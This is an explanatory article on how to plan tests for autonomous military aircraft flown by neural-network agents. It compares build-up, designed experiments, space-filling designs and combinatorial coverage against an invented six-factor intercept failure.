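# Test planning for autonomous military aircraft flown by deep neural networks

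## What a flight-test plan decides and what a trained network changes

Before an aircraft's first test flight, the test team writes a plan that fixes which conditions the crew will fly, what the instruments will record and how much data will be enough. For most of military aviation's history, these plans were for aircraft with a human pilot on board. A neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on a computer, now does some of the flying on a few aircraft. The best known is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes US plans for more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jets with a degree of autonomy new to high-performance air combat.

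Such a network is an agent, meaning that it chooses the aircraft's actions based on what it observes. Nobody can list in advance what it will do in every situation, but the test team must still choose a limited number of situations to test.

### What goes into the plan

A flight-test plan is made up of test points. Each test point is a set of conditions, such as a level turn at a given altitude and airspeed, under which the team tries the aircraft or its simulation and takes measurements. The operating envelope is the full set of conditions in which the aircraft must work. Altitude and airspeed vary continuously, so no team could fly every combination of even those two, and planners must choose a sample.

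The 412th Test Wing, which runs flight tests at Edwards, has its own method for making that choice. *Test Plan Author's Guide* (Carlson, Liebmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how planners derive test objectives from the customer's requirements, then measures of performance from each objective. For every measure, they state how they will gather the data, when they will stop, what they expect to find and what counts as good. One example measures how carrying the AIM-9X air-to-air missile affects an aircraft's specific range, the distance flown per pound of fuel. Modelling predicts that the missile will reduce specific range by less than 10 percent at subsonic speeds and by up to 14 percent at supersonic speeds. The crew flies three test points at each condition. A loss under 10 percent counts as good, one from 10 up to 15 percent as borderline, and anything worse as deficient.

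Under the usual stopping rule, a test is complete when the crew has flown the listed points correctly and the team has the data, even if the aircraft performs poorly. Carlson and colleagues also want the plan to name the source of each expected result, including the model's version number, so that the team can recognise a malfunction and decide whether to continue.

Going on to the next test point is the dangerous part, and the usual safeguard is build-up, which means flying the least hazardous points first and continuing only when results match prediction. In a typical version, described in Jespersen (2021), *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, the crew goes from low g to high, from small control inputs to large ones and from low airspeed to high. Jespersen, a Navy test pilot, argues that this order is not always the safest. The T-6B trainer rolls slowly at low and medium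 speeds, so if the pilot makes only a small sideways stick input during a full roll, the nose drops a long way while the aircraft is upside down and the roll ends in a steep dive. It is safer to start with the larger input. The engines of the T-38C jet trainer can flame out after ordinary throttle movements at high altitude and low speed, which is a reason to start fast. Both corrections depend on already knowing how the aircraft handles.

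Safety review draws on the same kind of knowledge. Before a test goes ahead, independent reviewers check that the team has found the hazards and dealt with them. For test dives, the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) requires the team to brief the reviewers on the simulation tools behind its safety margin against hitting the ground, and on how that margin shaped the build-up. Demsher warns reviewers against relying on the margin without understanding the assumptions that produced it.

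The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the two phases into which the Air Force has traditionally divided testing (DAF is the Department of the Air Force). In developmental testing, engineers check that the aircraft is safe to fly and meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, representative crews check whether it can do its mission under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

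### From the tested points to the rest of the envelope

A short list of test points can represent a whole flight envelope because engineers can use physics to predict what happens between them. They have equations for drag and fuel flow, which mostly change smoothly with speed and altitude, with exceptions in known places such as near the speed of sound. The flights test this model as well as the aircraft. If the measured loss of range agrees with the model wherever the crew flew, the team has good reason to trust the model between those points, and the contractor can draw up new flight-manual charts.

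On a conventional aircraft, the pilot decides what to do when a target turns in an unexpected direction or the radar shows a false contact. Physics does not determine the right response. The test team has to establish that the aircraft responds properly to the controls, and the Air Force trains and qualifies the pilot separately. No test plan has ever had to list the pilot's decisions, so the pilot handles any situations the planners did not foresee.

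Replacing the pilot with an agent removes the pilot's contribution. The airframe still obeys the same equations, but its commands now come from a function that no physical law describes, so good behaviour at two test points does not guarantee good behaviour halfway between them.

The National Academies committee calls it a certainty that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It also makes the stronger claim that test processes which served the Air Force well for some 70 years fail for AI. Much of its argument for that claim is about how often developers retrain their models, which fits badly with a process that sharply separates developmental from operational testing. The narrower point about unfamiliar conditions holds either way. If testers can't trust a prediction of how the aircraft will behave, they have no expected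 result to compare a flight with, and the rule "continue only when results match prediction" gives the crew little guidance.

Carlson and colleagues distinguish ordinary testing from experimentation, where neither theory nor design-based modelling predicts the answer well. Much of what a team does with a new agent is experimentation in that sense, even if the plan calls it testing. Carlson and colleagues also allow simulation to replace some ground or flight testing when a system needs a very large set of test points, as an agent plainly does.

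### How training produces an agent

A common way to make an agent is reinforcement learning. The developers let a network fly a simulated aircraft, score what happens and adjust the network so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Search, an Air Force test pilot, wrote a small training environment called Tunnel in which all the parts are easy to see. A simulated F-16 has to fly down a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide and high. Touching a wall ends the attempt. The same cycle runs at every time step:

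1. The network receives an observation. In the last version that Search describes, this consists of the distance to the nearest wall in nine directions over the latest four time steps, 36 numbers in all.
2. The network turns those numbers into an action, which means positions for the stick, throttle and rudder.
3. A flight model of 13 equations works out how the aircraft moves in response.
4. A reward function awards points or penalties for the result.

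The training algorithm then changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, so as to raise the expected total score:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here θ is the full set of weights, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the points at successive time steps. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so early points count for more than late ones, and E is the average over many attempts. At the start the weights are random and the aircraft soon hits a wall. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the network's usual result from a similar position and lowers the probability of the others. Search used proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, so that one unusual batch does not undo earlier progress.

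The developers choose the observations, the actions, the reward and the range of simulated situations, and training produces the behaviour from these. Nobody writes a rule such as "wall close on the left, roll right". Because J is an average over the simulated situations, a situation that seldom comes up in the simulator has little effect on the weights, and one that never comes up has none. Testers may therefore find that an agent with an excellent score still handles some situations badly.

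The simulator may also leave out whole kinds of difficulty. Search points out that the agent on the X-62A received the opponent's position and motion as ready-made data, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers. An aircraft in service would have to work these out from its own sensors. Radar warning receivers raise false alarms, infrared cameras lose a target against a low-contrast sky, and an enemy may jam GPS. An agent's operating envelope therefore has to include the quality of its information as well as speed and altitude. Teams do build up to flight in stages, first with simulation in software and then with simulation that connects the real hardware. This sequence limits the damage a failure can do at each stage, but it doesn't help the team decide where in the envelope to look for failures.

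### Why the code is little help

Engineers can also read conventional software. If a program contains the instruction "below 500 feet, climb", a reviewer can find the line, question the number and write a test that triggers the instruction. Testers also count the lines their tests have executed, since a line that has never run may contain an undetected mistake. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older forms of AI, in which people wrote the rules, as ordinary software that can be tested with ordinary methods.

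The program that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The same lines run for a head-on pass at 30,000 feet and a tail chase at 5,000. The first test point executes practically all of them, so line coverage is near 100 percent after one run and cannot show what a second run adds. It is still worth measuring because it can help catch a crash or a confusion of feet with metres in the code around the network.

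A good agent differs from a bad one in the values of its weights, but no one can tell which is which by reading them. The Department of Defense notes that a learned model's parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, and that computer vision models can have hundreds of millions of them. An agent that flies an aircraft may be far smaller, but no one can read even a few thousand weights as a set of rules when they all act on the output together.

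### Three things that "non-deterministic" can mean

Engineers often call agents "non-deterministic", a word that covers three different problems. A test that is right for one can be useless for another.

Taken literally, it means that outputs are random, so the same observation can produce different actions. This happens during reinforcement learning, where the network usually gives a probability to each action and the software draws one at random so that training explores alternatives. For flight, the developers can turn off the random draw and have the software always take the most probable action. If they leave it on, a single run at a test point is one draw from a distribution, and the team has to repeat the point to learn how often the agent succeeds there.

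A deterministic agent can look random if it is very sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose it breaks left when the target starts 10.0 miles away and right when the target starts 10.1 miles away. Crews cannot repeat an intercept to within a tenth of a mile, so repeated flights give different results for no visible reason. Each action also changes the agent's next observation, so a tiny difference in the first second can grow into a different manoeuvre by the thirtieth. Testers can check for this sensitivity by running a cluster of closely spaced test points, most easily in simulation, where they control the starting conditions exactly.

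An agent's behaviour can also be fixed, repeatable and even smooth, yet still surprise testers because nobody predicted it. The agent does the same wrong thing every time certain conditions arise, but no one has tested it in those conditions. Repeating an old test point wastes flying time, because only a new point can reveal the behaviour.

The Department of Defense nearly makes this separation in its list of reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The list has separate entries for unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, and the complexity and opacity of some models, but no separate entry for random output. In everyday talk people mix these meanings, and they did so before neural networks. Art Tomassetti, chairman of the Flight Test Safety Committee, recalls in the newsletter that carried Jespersen's article that an engineer once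 described a digital flight control system to him as having a "non-unique solution". The same stick movement might move the aileron one time and the horizontal tail the next. The system probably followed a fixed rule that also used speed, altitude and other quantities, but its behavior would sound random to a pilot who did not have those quantities in mind.

### Three questions and an invented example

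Any plan for testing an agent has to answer three questions:

1. Which test points should the team choose?
2. How many are enough?
3. What do the results say about conditions that nobody tested?

For a conventional aircraft, planners choose test points largely from the requirements and known hazards, set the number of points from the completion criteria, and use physics to extend the results to the rest of the flight envelope. Official test guidance adds statistical designs for choosing the points and deciding how many to fly. When a trained neural network flies the aircraft, all three decisions need a new justification, and the candidate justifications are easier to compare on a case where the truth is known.

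In this invented example, an agent has to intercept a target aircraft. Six factors, which are conditions that the testers vary, describe each attempt. The values that the testers choose for a factor are its levels. The response, which is what the testers measure, is a pass if the agent completes the intercept and a fail if it does not. The testers divide the range of each factor into thirds (lowest, middle and highest), which splits the operating envelope into 3⁶ = 729 cells of equal size.

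| Factor | Meaning | Third in which the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting range | Distance to the target when the intercept begins | Middle |
| Aspect angle | How far the attacker sits from the target's tail, seen from the target | Middle |
| Altitude | Height at which the intercept begins | Middle |
| Closure speed | Rate at which the distance to the target shrinks | Lowest |
| Target turn rate | How quickly the target changes heading | Lowest |
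| Sensor delay | Age of the target data when they reach the agent | Lowest |

The agent always fails when all six conditions in the right-hand column hold together, and never fails otherwise. Its failure region, the part of the operating envelope in which it fails, is therefore a single cell that makes up 1/729 of the space, or about 0.14 percent. The testers do not know that a failure region exists.

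This is fixed but unpredicted behaviour, as described in the previous section, and knowing only some of the conditions that cause it helps testers little. If they hold one factor in its bad third and pick the other five at random, the agent fails once in 243 attempts on average. The rate rises to 1 in 27 with three factors in their bad thirds and 1 in 3 with five, so even then a single test would probably end in a pass. Training was also unlikely to remove the fault, because a simulator that sampled the envelope evenly would have produced it in only one attempt out of 729, which would hardly have changed the average score.

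Build-up offers no protection, because the conditions in which the agent fails look easy: the distance closes slowly, the target barely turns and the data are fresh. A cautious team would start testing in that part of the envelope, and the agent would pass in 26 of its 27 cells.

The obvious remedy is to test every cell once, which is easy in simulation. In the air it would be a heavy demand for one task of one agent, since the whole 412th Test Wing flies about 1,900 test missions a year with some 90 aircraft, according to the National Academies. Real campaigns can be very small. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 that used the X-62A to test a system for enforcing safety limits and comprised 14 test points. If 14 points were placed at random in the invented envelope, the chance that any of them would land in the failing cell would be about 2 percent.

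Testing every cell works here only because the failure fills exactly one cell. A tester who had drawn the boundaries elsewhere could test every cell and still miss it. In other respects, the example probably makes the failure harder to find than it would be in practice. A real agent might become slower or clumsier near the conditions where it fails, and a team that recorded the miss distance instead of only pass or fail might notice the decline before the agent failed.

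## Designed experiments under the Pentagon's test rules

A team that can run only a few dozen test points out of 729 cells needs a rule for picking them. The Pentagon's usual rule comes from design of experiments, a branch of statistics in which testers change several factors at once in a planned pattern to estimate each factor's effect from few runs. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the official who oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, issued guidance on the method in October 2010. In a later checklist, DOT&E asks planners to write down the goal of each stage of testing, a numerical measure for each goal, the factors and their levels, how the team will control them, and a plan for the analysis.

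### What current rules ask of a test plan

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational testers to build their plans with statistics or related scientific methods, such as design of experiments. A plan must at least state the test's purpose, schedule, place and resources, the data the team needs and why, and the test's limitations and their likely effect on the evaluation. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E must approve the plan before testing starts and agree to later changes. The instruction also calls for sequential testing, in which early results shape later tests, so a team that wants to adjust its tests this way has good reason to write that into the plan from the start.

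A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers systems that contain AI. Their test plans must also explain how the test data relate to the training data, when and how often the developers train each model (including during the test itself), and how changes in performance relate to earlier testing. During testing, testers must define the operational space and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space". This is difficult because most of the space will be untested, and the manual lets testers choose the rationale. Its examples of up-to-date methods are combinatorial testing (systematically trying combinations of inputs), differential testing (comparing the outputs of similar programs) and fuzz testing (feeding in random and unexpected inputs).

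The manual also suggests two ways to judge whether a test is adequate. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or check whether the test data include the combinations of features that occur in real operations. Both methods suit a network that labels images, because its developers have a fixed set of examples to compare with. An agent trained by reinforcement learning generates its own examples by flying in a simulator, so it is much less clear what testers would compare the test data with.

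The Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI from the manual until test procedures for these techniques mature. An agent that learned to intercept targets through reinforcement learning in a simulator therefore falls under the general instruction, and its testers have no AI-specific procedures to follow.

The documents seem to have remained unchanged into spring 2026, though the evidence is thin. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and shows no amendments to these documents, but it omits the AI manual. The Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page (the Pentagon now uses that name too) had no new announcements in April. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO's recommendation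 was about giving testers a say in early acquisition planning and did not specifically address neural networks.

### Two guidebooks that pull in different directions

The Pentagon gives advice on developmental testing in guidebooks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends three methods for every autonomous system, one of which includes design of experiments. The stated reason is to get the most information from the fewest tests.

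Efficient testing alone seems inadequate for the number of possible conditions and scenarios, which the same guidebook says "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". The guidebook lists ten weather factors, such as humidity and sun angle, eight terrain factors and seven kinds of background clutter. If each of these 25 factors had only three levels, there would be 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, combinations, not counting enemy actions. At one second of computing per simulated run, a thousand processors would need about 27 years to try them all. The Department of Defense accepts that such numbers effectively rule out comprehensive testing of a whole system. Yet the guidebook's chapter on simulation credits simulation with addressing all operational conditions and edge cases, which is not feasible with so many combinations.

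Statisticians developed designed experiments for cases in which testing every combination costs too much, so that a few results can represent the rest. They may not do so for a neural network, and the two guidebooks differ on this point. In its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warned that designed experiments have to interpolate between tested points. They assume a continuous response and use the scatter at the tested points to bound the error between them. For systems with machine learning, the department expected such methods to overestimate predictability and miss the worst behaviour. The September guidebook's chapter on statistical techniques has no such warning, and the only drawbacks it lists are the initial expense of planning and the need for people who know statistics.

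### How a two-level design works

In the simplest designed experiment, each factor has two levels, usually near the ends of its range. In the six-factor intercept test, the starting range is short or long, the altitude is low or high, and so on. Running every combination, called a full factorial design, takes 2⁶ = 64 runs. If the operating envelope is a six-dimensional box, the 64 runs sit at its corners.

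A pass or fail result gives little information, so suppose the testers also time each intercept (these times are invented, like the rest of the example). The main effect of a factor is the average time over the 32 runs at its high level minus the average over the 32 runs at its low level. For example, intercepts might take 15 seconds longer, on average, when the target turns hard. The testers use all 64 runs to estimate the main effect of each of the six factors. Varying one factor at a time from a baseline would take 224 runs to give equally precise estimates.

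Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A hard turn might add only 5 seconds when the agent gets fresh target data but 25 seconds when the data are old. The interaction is half the difference between those two effects, or 10 seconds. With each low level coded as −1 and each high level as +1, the testers can put everything into one equation:

time = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + e

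Here xᵢ is the coded level of factor i, b₀ is the overall average, each bᵢ is half a main effect, each bᵢⱼ is half an interaction, and e is random scatter. Six factors give six main effects and 15 interactions, so the equation has 22 coefficients, including b₀. To predict the result at an untested point, the testers put in values of x between −1 and +1.

A half fraction cuts the test to 32 runs by keeping only the corners where the six x values multiply to +1. In those runs, the x value for altitude always equals the product of the other five, so the analysis cannot separate the main effect of altitude from the interaction among the other five factors. Likewise, it cannot separate a two-factor interaction from the interaction among the remaining four. Testers accept this because they expect interactions among four or five factors to be close to zero.

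Most teams add a few centre points, where every factor is at the middle of its range. If the equation is right, the average time at the centre equals the average over the corners. A clear difference means the response is curved somewhere in between, but does not show which factor is responsible.

The order of the runs matters too. If a crew flies all the low-altitude points in the morning and all the high-altitude points in the afternoon, a change in the wind will look like an effect of altitude. Flying the points in random order prevents this. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a worked example for a software-intensive system, identifies confusing factors with uncontrolled variables in this way as the major risk of incomplete randomisation. But build-up requires flying the least hazardous points first, so the order can't be fully random. A sensible compromise is to randomise within each stage,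 though differences between stages may still be due to the weather.

The number of runs needed depends on the desired statistical power, which is the probability that the experiment detects an effect of a given size. With N runs, the standard error of a main effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the scatter between repeated runs at the same conditions. Suppose σ is known in advance to be 10 seconds, and the team wants to detect any factor that changes the time by 10 seconds, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm per factor. The power is then about 98 percent with 64 runs, 81 percent with 32 and 52 percent with 16. DOT&E (2013) wrote in a memo on test adequacy that a test with low power "might fail to detect true system flaws".

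### The standard designs on the six-factor example

High statistical power would not reveal the flaw in the example, which appears only when three factors are in their middle thirds and the other three are in their lowest. No corner has a factor in its middle third, so the agent passes all 64 runs. It also passes at the centre, where closure speed, turn rate and delay are too high to trigger the failure. A team could fly the full factorial a hundred times, bring the power for main effects close to 100 percent, and still never see the failure.

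| Design | Runs | Runs in the failing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level half fraction | 32 | 0 |
| Two-level full factorial | 64 | 0 |
| Two-level full factorial with 6 centre points | 70 | 0 |
| Box–Behnken design | 54 | 1 or 0, depending on how the team assigns the factors |
| Three-level full factorial | 729 | 1 |

The Box–Behnken design is a standard choice when testers expect curvature. Apart from six centre points, each run sets three factors to their extremes and the other three to their middle values. The invented failure happens to need three extremes and three middle values too. The design uses only 6 of the 20 possible trios of factors, so a team that assigned factors to its columns at random would have a 30 percent chance of testing the failing cell. If the failure had needed four middle values, the chance would have been zero.

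The three-level factorial has a run in every cell, so it finds the failure once, but the usual analysis greatly understates it. Suppose the testers fit all 729 results with a model that contains the average, the main effects and the two-factor interactions, treating the three levels as separate categories. At the failing cell, the average contributes 1/729 to the predicted probability of failure, each of the six main effects adds 2/729, and each of the 15 interactions adds 4/729. The total is 73/729, so the model predicts a 10 percent chance of failure where the agent always fails. Anyone who looked at the raw data would notice the failed run and investigate, but someone given only the fitted model would see a mild weakness.

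### Assumptions that a neural agent can break

Designed experiments have a long record of success because most systems behave as the method assumes. Six assumptions matter here, and for several of them the evidence about trained agents is more general than is ideal.

Testers assume that only a few factors matter and that they have listed them all. For an airframe, they can use the equations of flight to choose the factors, but a neural network may respond to something nobody thought of. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical self-driving vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, because red was enough to identify stop signs in training. A tester who varied only the sign's size, distance and angle would never find this fault, because it depends on the colour of everything else in view.

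A neural network can produce a strong interaction among many factors with very few units, although fractional designs assume such interactions are weak. For example, six small groups of units could each output 1 when one condition of the example's failure holds and 0 when it does not. A single further unit can add the six outputs, subtract 5 and output the result if it is positive or 0 if it is not. This unit outputs 1 when all six conditions hold and 0 in every other case, so it is a pure six-factor interaction. The construction proves only that a network can contain such an interaction. How far a half fraction can be trusted depends on how often training produces one in a flying agent, which is an empirical question.

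The response should also change smoothly between test points. When an older system's response changes abruptly, engineers usually know the threshold. Two-way voice communication, for example, deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense points out that for most uses of machine learning, no theory predicts where such thresholds lie, and performance can be unacceptable anywhere in the envelope, not just at its edges. The department gives no measurements from aircraft agents, but abrupt changes are plausible in them. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action will switch from a left turn to a right turn where the two scores cross, even if both scores change smoothly.

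The power calculation uses one value of σ for the whole envelope. A deterministic agent in a deterministic simulator gives the same result every time a test point is repeated, so σ is zero and the formula gives perfect power for any number of runs. The uncertainty is about how the agent performs between the tested points, which repetition doesn't measure. With pass-or-fail results, a single σ doesn't fit the whole envelope, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. That variance is about 25 times larger where the agent succeeds half the time than where it succeeds 99 percent of the time.

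Designed experiments also require factors that the tester can set. A test team can choose the starting conditions of an intercept, but not what the model observes half a minute later. The Department of Defense notes that testers may be unable to reproduce the model's inputs exactly. Two flights at nominally the same test point may therefore test the model on different inputs.

Finally, the system under test must not change until the test is over. Some systems can keep learning in service, and the Department of Defense describes their test results as only a snapshot. Such a system can drift, or lose nearly all its original training as new experience replaces it. Learning in service is still uncommon, but retraining between flights is a more common problem. According to the manual on operational testing, several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. If a team flies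 32 points with one version and 32 with the next, averages pooled across all the points won't describe either version.

Testers can deal with several of these problems by freezing the agent's weights during the test, recording its actual inputs and using a statistical model made for pass-or-fail data. High-order interactions and sudden jumps are harder to deal with, because the evidence for them lies at test points the design leaves out.

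### Where designed experiments still earn their place

Designed experiments can still be useful for estimating an agent's average performance. The 64 corner runs missed the failure, but the 100 percent success rate they suggested is close to the true average over the invented envelope, which is 728/729, or 99.86 percent. The February guidebook also says that traditional designed experiments may be enough to estimate the average, while finding the worst case calls for a search in which each result guides the next attempt. According to the Department of Defense, reinforcement learning has no general measure of performance beyond the success rate, so a good estimate of the average is worth having. A factorial design gives every corner equal weight, so a team that wants the average over real missions has to weight the results by how often each kind of condition occurs.

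Designed experiments are also useful for comparing two versions of an agent. The team runs both versions at the same 32 points in simulation and analyses the differences. If each version's times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds and the two sets of times are uncorrelated, the difference between the average times has a standard error of 2.5 seconds. If the same conditions tend to be slow for both versions, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.1 seconds. The comparison also shows under which of the tested conditions the new version got worse, which a single overall score would not show.

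Designed experiments can also screen factors, which is useful for a team that needs to shorten a list of 25 candidates. Eight runs are enough to estimate all six main effects if interactions are negligible. The choice of response is critical because a pass-or-fail measure would make every factor in the example look inactive, and the team would drop the six that cause the failure. Measuring miss distance or time might reveal the effects of some of them.

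The case for designed experiments is strongest when they are the first stage of a longer test campaign. In the cycle that the Department of Defense recommends, the team runs large batches of cheap simulations, uses the results to discard conditions that would teach it little, and saves accurate but expensive tests for the rest. If the expensive results disagree with the cheap ones, the team repairs the simulation and repeats the batch. This is sensible, and later methods that choose each test point from the results so far build on the same idea. But discarding conditions can hide failures. By the guidebook's standard, tests that the agent is already known to pass easily are poor value. The failure in the example lies among conditions that look easy, so a team that discarded them after the first batch would miss it.

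The September guidebook's chapter on statistical techniques refers readers to a Pentagon centre of expertise in test statistics, a planning guide and a handbook on validating simulations. It contains no designed experiment on a trained agent, with a list of runs and a result, so readers have to take the benefits of such experiments for this kind of system largely on trust.

### Filling the space instead of its corners

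The usual replacement for a factorial design, at least in simulation, is a space-filling design, which spreads test points through the whole envelope and makes no assumption that the response is simple. The best-known kind is the Latin hypercube. To make one with 64 points, the tester does the following:

1. Divide the range of each factor into 64 equal slices.
2. Shuffle the numbers 1 to 64 separately for each factor.
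3. Build the first test point from the first number in each shuffled list, the second point from the second numbers, and so on, with a random position inside each slice.

Each factor now takes 64 values instead of the two used in the factorial. Some shuffles leave the points in clumps, so software typically tries many and keeps one in which the closest points are as far apart as possible. The testers can then fit a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulation that takes little compute to run and can follow bends and ridges in the results. The September guidebook recommends such models for large simulations, with a separate one for each component if necessary.

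In the six-factor example, a 64-point Latin hypercube has about a 1 in 12 chance of putting a point in the failing cell, which is far better than zero but still poor. Even with 729 points, the chance is only about 64 percent, because some cells get several points and others get none. The points cover each factor evenly, and nearly every pair of factors, but coverage drops quickly for combinations of more factors. The figures below are for 64 points placed at random, and a Latin hypercube does slightly better.

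| Factors considered together | Combinations of thirds | Share containing at least one of 64 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | Over 99% |
| 3 | 27 | 91% |
| 4 | 81 | 55% |
| 5 | 243 | 23% |
| 6 | 729 | 8% |

Adding factors does not reduce the chance of finding a failure that does not depend on them. If the test has 12 factors and the failure involves only six, the chance stays at about 1 in 12, whereas a full two-level factorial would grow from 64 runs to 4,096. But if the failure occurs only when each of the 12 factors is in a particular third of its range, it occupies one cell in 531,441, and the team would need more than 46,000 points for the same chance. The Department of Defense suggests dividing up the envelope, increasing the sample or using principal component analysis. Principal component analysis replaces correlated variables with a smaller number of combined ones, so it helps little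 when the testers have deliberately varied the factors independently.

Unlike a factorial design, a space-filling design rarely tests the extremes, where many of the airframe's own limits lie. The chance that a given point has all six factors within a tenth of the range from either end is about 0.006 percent. A space-filling design also separates the effects of individual factors less cleanly. It is awkward to fly, because a crew would have to set up 64 different altitudes and 64 different closure speeds, most of them more precisely than it can hold them. A team may therefore want to add corner points, or to replace even spacing with a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two or three factors at least once.

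## Coverage measures for inputs and for neurons

Covering arrays come from a simple idea in software testing, which is to list the combinations of conditions that could matter and count how many the tests include. This count, called combinatorial coverage, also quantifies one of the adequacy checks in the Pentagon's manual on AI-enabled systems. Other researchers instead record which of the network's neurons the tests have activated. Neurons are the small units that add up inputs and pass on a result. Both methods produce a percentage, and a test team needs to know what it can conclude when that percentage reaches 100.

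### Pairs, triples and covering arrays

A t-way combination is a choice of t factors with one level for each. "Lowest altitude with highest closure speed" is a two-way combination, or pair. In the six-factor intercept test there are 15 ways to choose two factors, and each choice has nine combinations of thirds, which makes 135 pairs. The same count gives 540 triples. The t-way coverage of a set of tests D is

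coverage = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of all valid t-way combinations and Dₜ is the set of those that appear in at least one test. The word "valid" leaves out combinations that cannot occur, such as a speed that the aircraft cannot reach at a given altitude.

Each test of six factors covers 15 pairs, so a team can cover all 135 with few tests. The team needs at least nine, because two three-level factors alone have nine combinations. NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, notes that the smallest size of a covering array is generally unknown. For the six-factor example, the following 12 tests are enough (L, M and H are the lowest, middle and highest thirds).

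| Test | Range | Aspect | Altitude | Closure | Turn rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | M | L | L | M |
| 2 | L | M | L | L | M | L |
| 3 | M | L | L | M | L | L |
| 4 | M | M | H | H | M | M |
| 5 | M | H | M | M | M | H |
| 6 | H | M | M | M | H | M |
| 7 | H | H | L | H | L | H |
| 8 | H | L | H | L | H | H |
| 9 | L | H | H | H | H | L |
| 10 | L | M | H | M | L | H |
| 11 | M | H | L | L | H | M |
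| 12 | H | L | M | H | M | L |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of L, M and H. A campaign as small as the X-62A flights of September 2024, which had 14 test points, could include the whole array. The crew could also fly the tests in any order without losing this pairwise coverage, so the array suits a build-up better than a randomised experiment does.

The agent passes all 12 tests. It fails only at M M M L L L, and no test in the table meets more than three of those six conditions.

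Covering all triples takes more tests, but 33 are enough. The tester splits the six factors into three pairs in five different ways, so that every two factors are paired exactly once, as in a round-robin tournament. For each split, the tester gives both factors in a pair the same level and gives each pair a different level. There are six ways to do that, so the five splits produce 30 tests. In the other three tests, the factors are all at their lowest third, all at their middle third or all at their highest third. These 33 tests also miss the failure, because none of them has exactly three factors at one level.

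A tester can even cover every combination of any five of the six factors and still miss the failing cell. If the levels of each factor are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the tester can run the first five factors through all 243 combinations and choose the sixth so that the sum of the six numbers always leaves the same remainder when divided by three. There are three such arrays, one for each remainder, and only one contains the failing cell.

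| Tests | Pairs (135) | Triples (540) | Fours (1,215) | Fives (1,458) | Cells (729) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 44% | 15% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 33 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 243 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

The last column is also the chance of testing the failing cell if the team matches the array's levels to the real ones at random. The same number of different cells chosen at random would have the same chance, so the array is no better than random selection for a six-factor failure. It is better when fewer factors are involved. If the agent failed whenever three particular conditions held, the 33-test array would be certain to reveal the failure, while 33 random tests would have a 71 percent chance.

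That certainty requires testers to know the factors in advance and divide continuous ones into levels, as Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*. A test in the lowest third of altitude takes place at one altitude, so it can miss a failure confined to a narrow band within that third. The array may also leave the cause of a failure unclear, because each failed test contains many combinations. However, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so an array for 25 factors is still practical when a factorial design would need too many tests.

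### How many factors it takes to cause a software failure

Whether testing pairs or triples is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide before a system fails, which researchers at NIST studied using records of real failures. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. This was a two-factor failure because it required both conditions, so any test set with full pairwise coverage of those settings would have triggered it.

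Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) compared several kinds of software. In a web server, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40 percent of the failures, and pairs of values caused another 30 percent. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 percent in total, according to the article's reprint in LogiGear Magazine, *Combinatorial Software Testing*. Nobody had yet seen a failure that needed a combination of seven values. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule and considers testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

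Testing only pairs of inputs is less reliable. Published estimates of the share of faults that pairwise testing could find range from 50 to 97 percent. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) cite a study of an expert system that planned a spacecraft's operations autonomously. Testing all pairs of inputs caught over 80 percent of the planning software's correctness and convergence bugs, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

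These figures are good evidence about software that people wrote. A plausible reason for them is that programmers' mistakes are often in code controlled by "if" statements, and few programmers write one with seven conditions. The records are also biased against failures that need many rare conditions, because these seldom occur, and when they do, engineers may never reproduce them or identify their cause.

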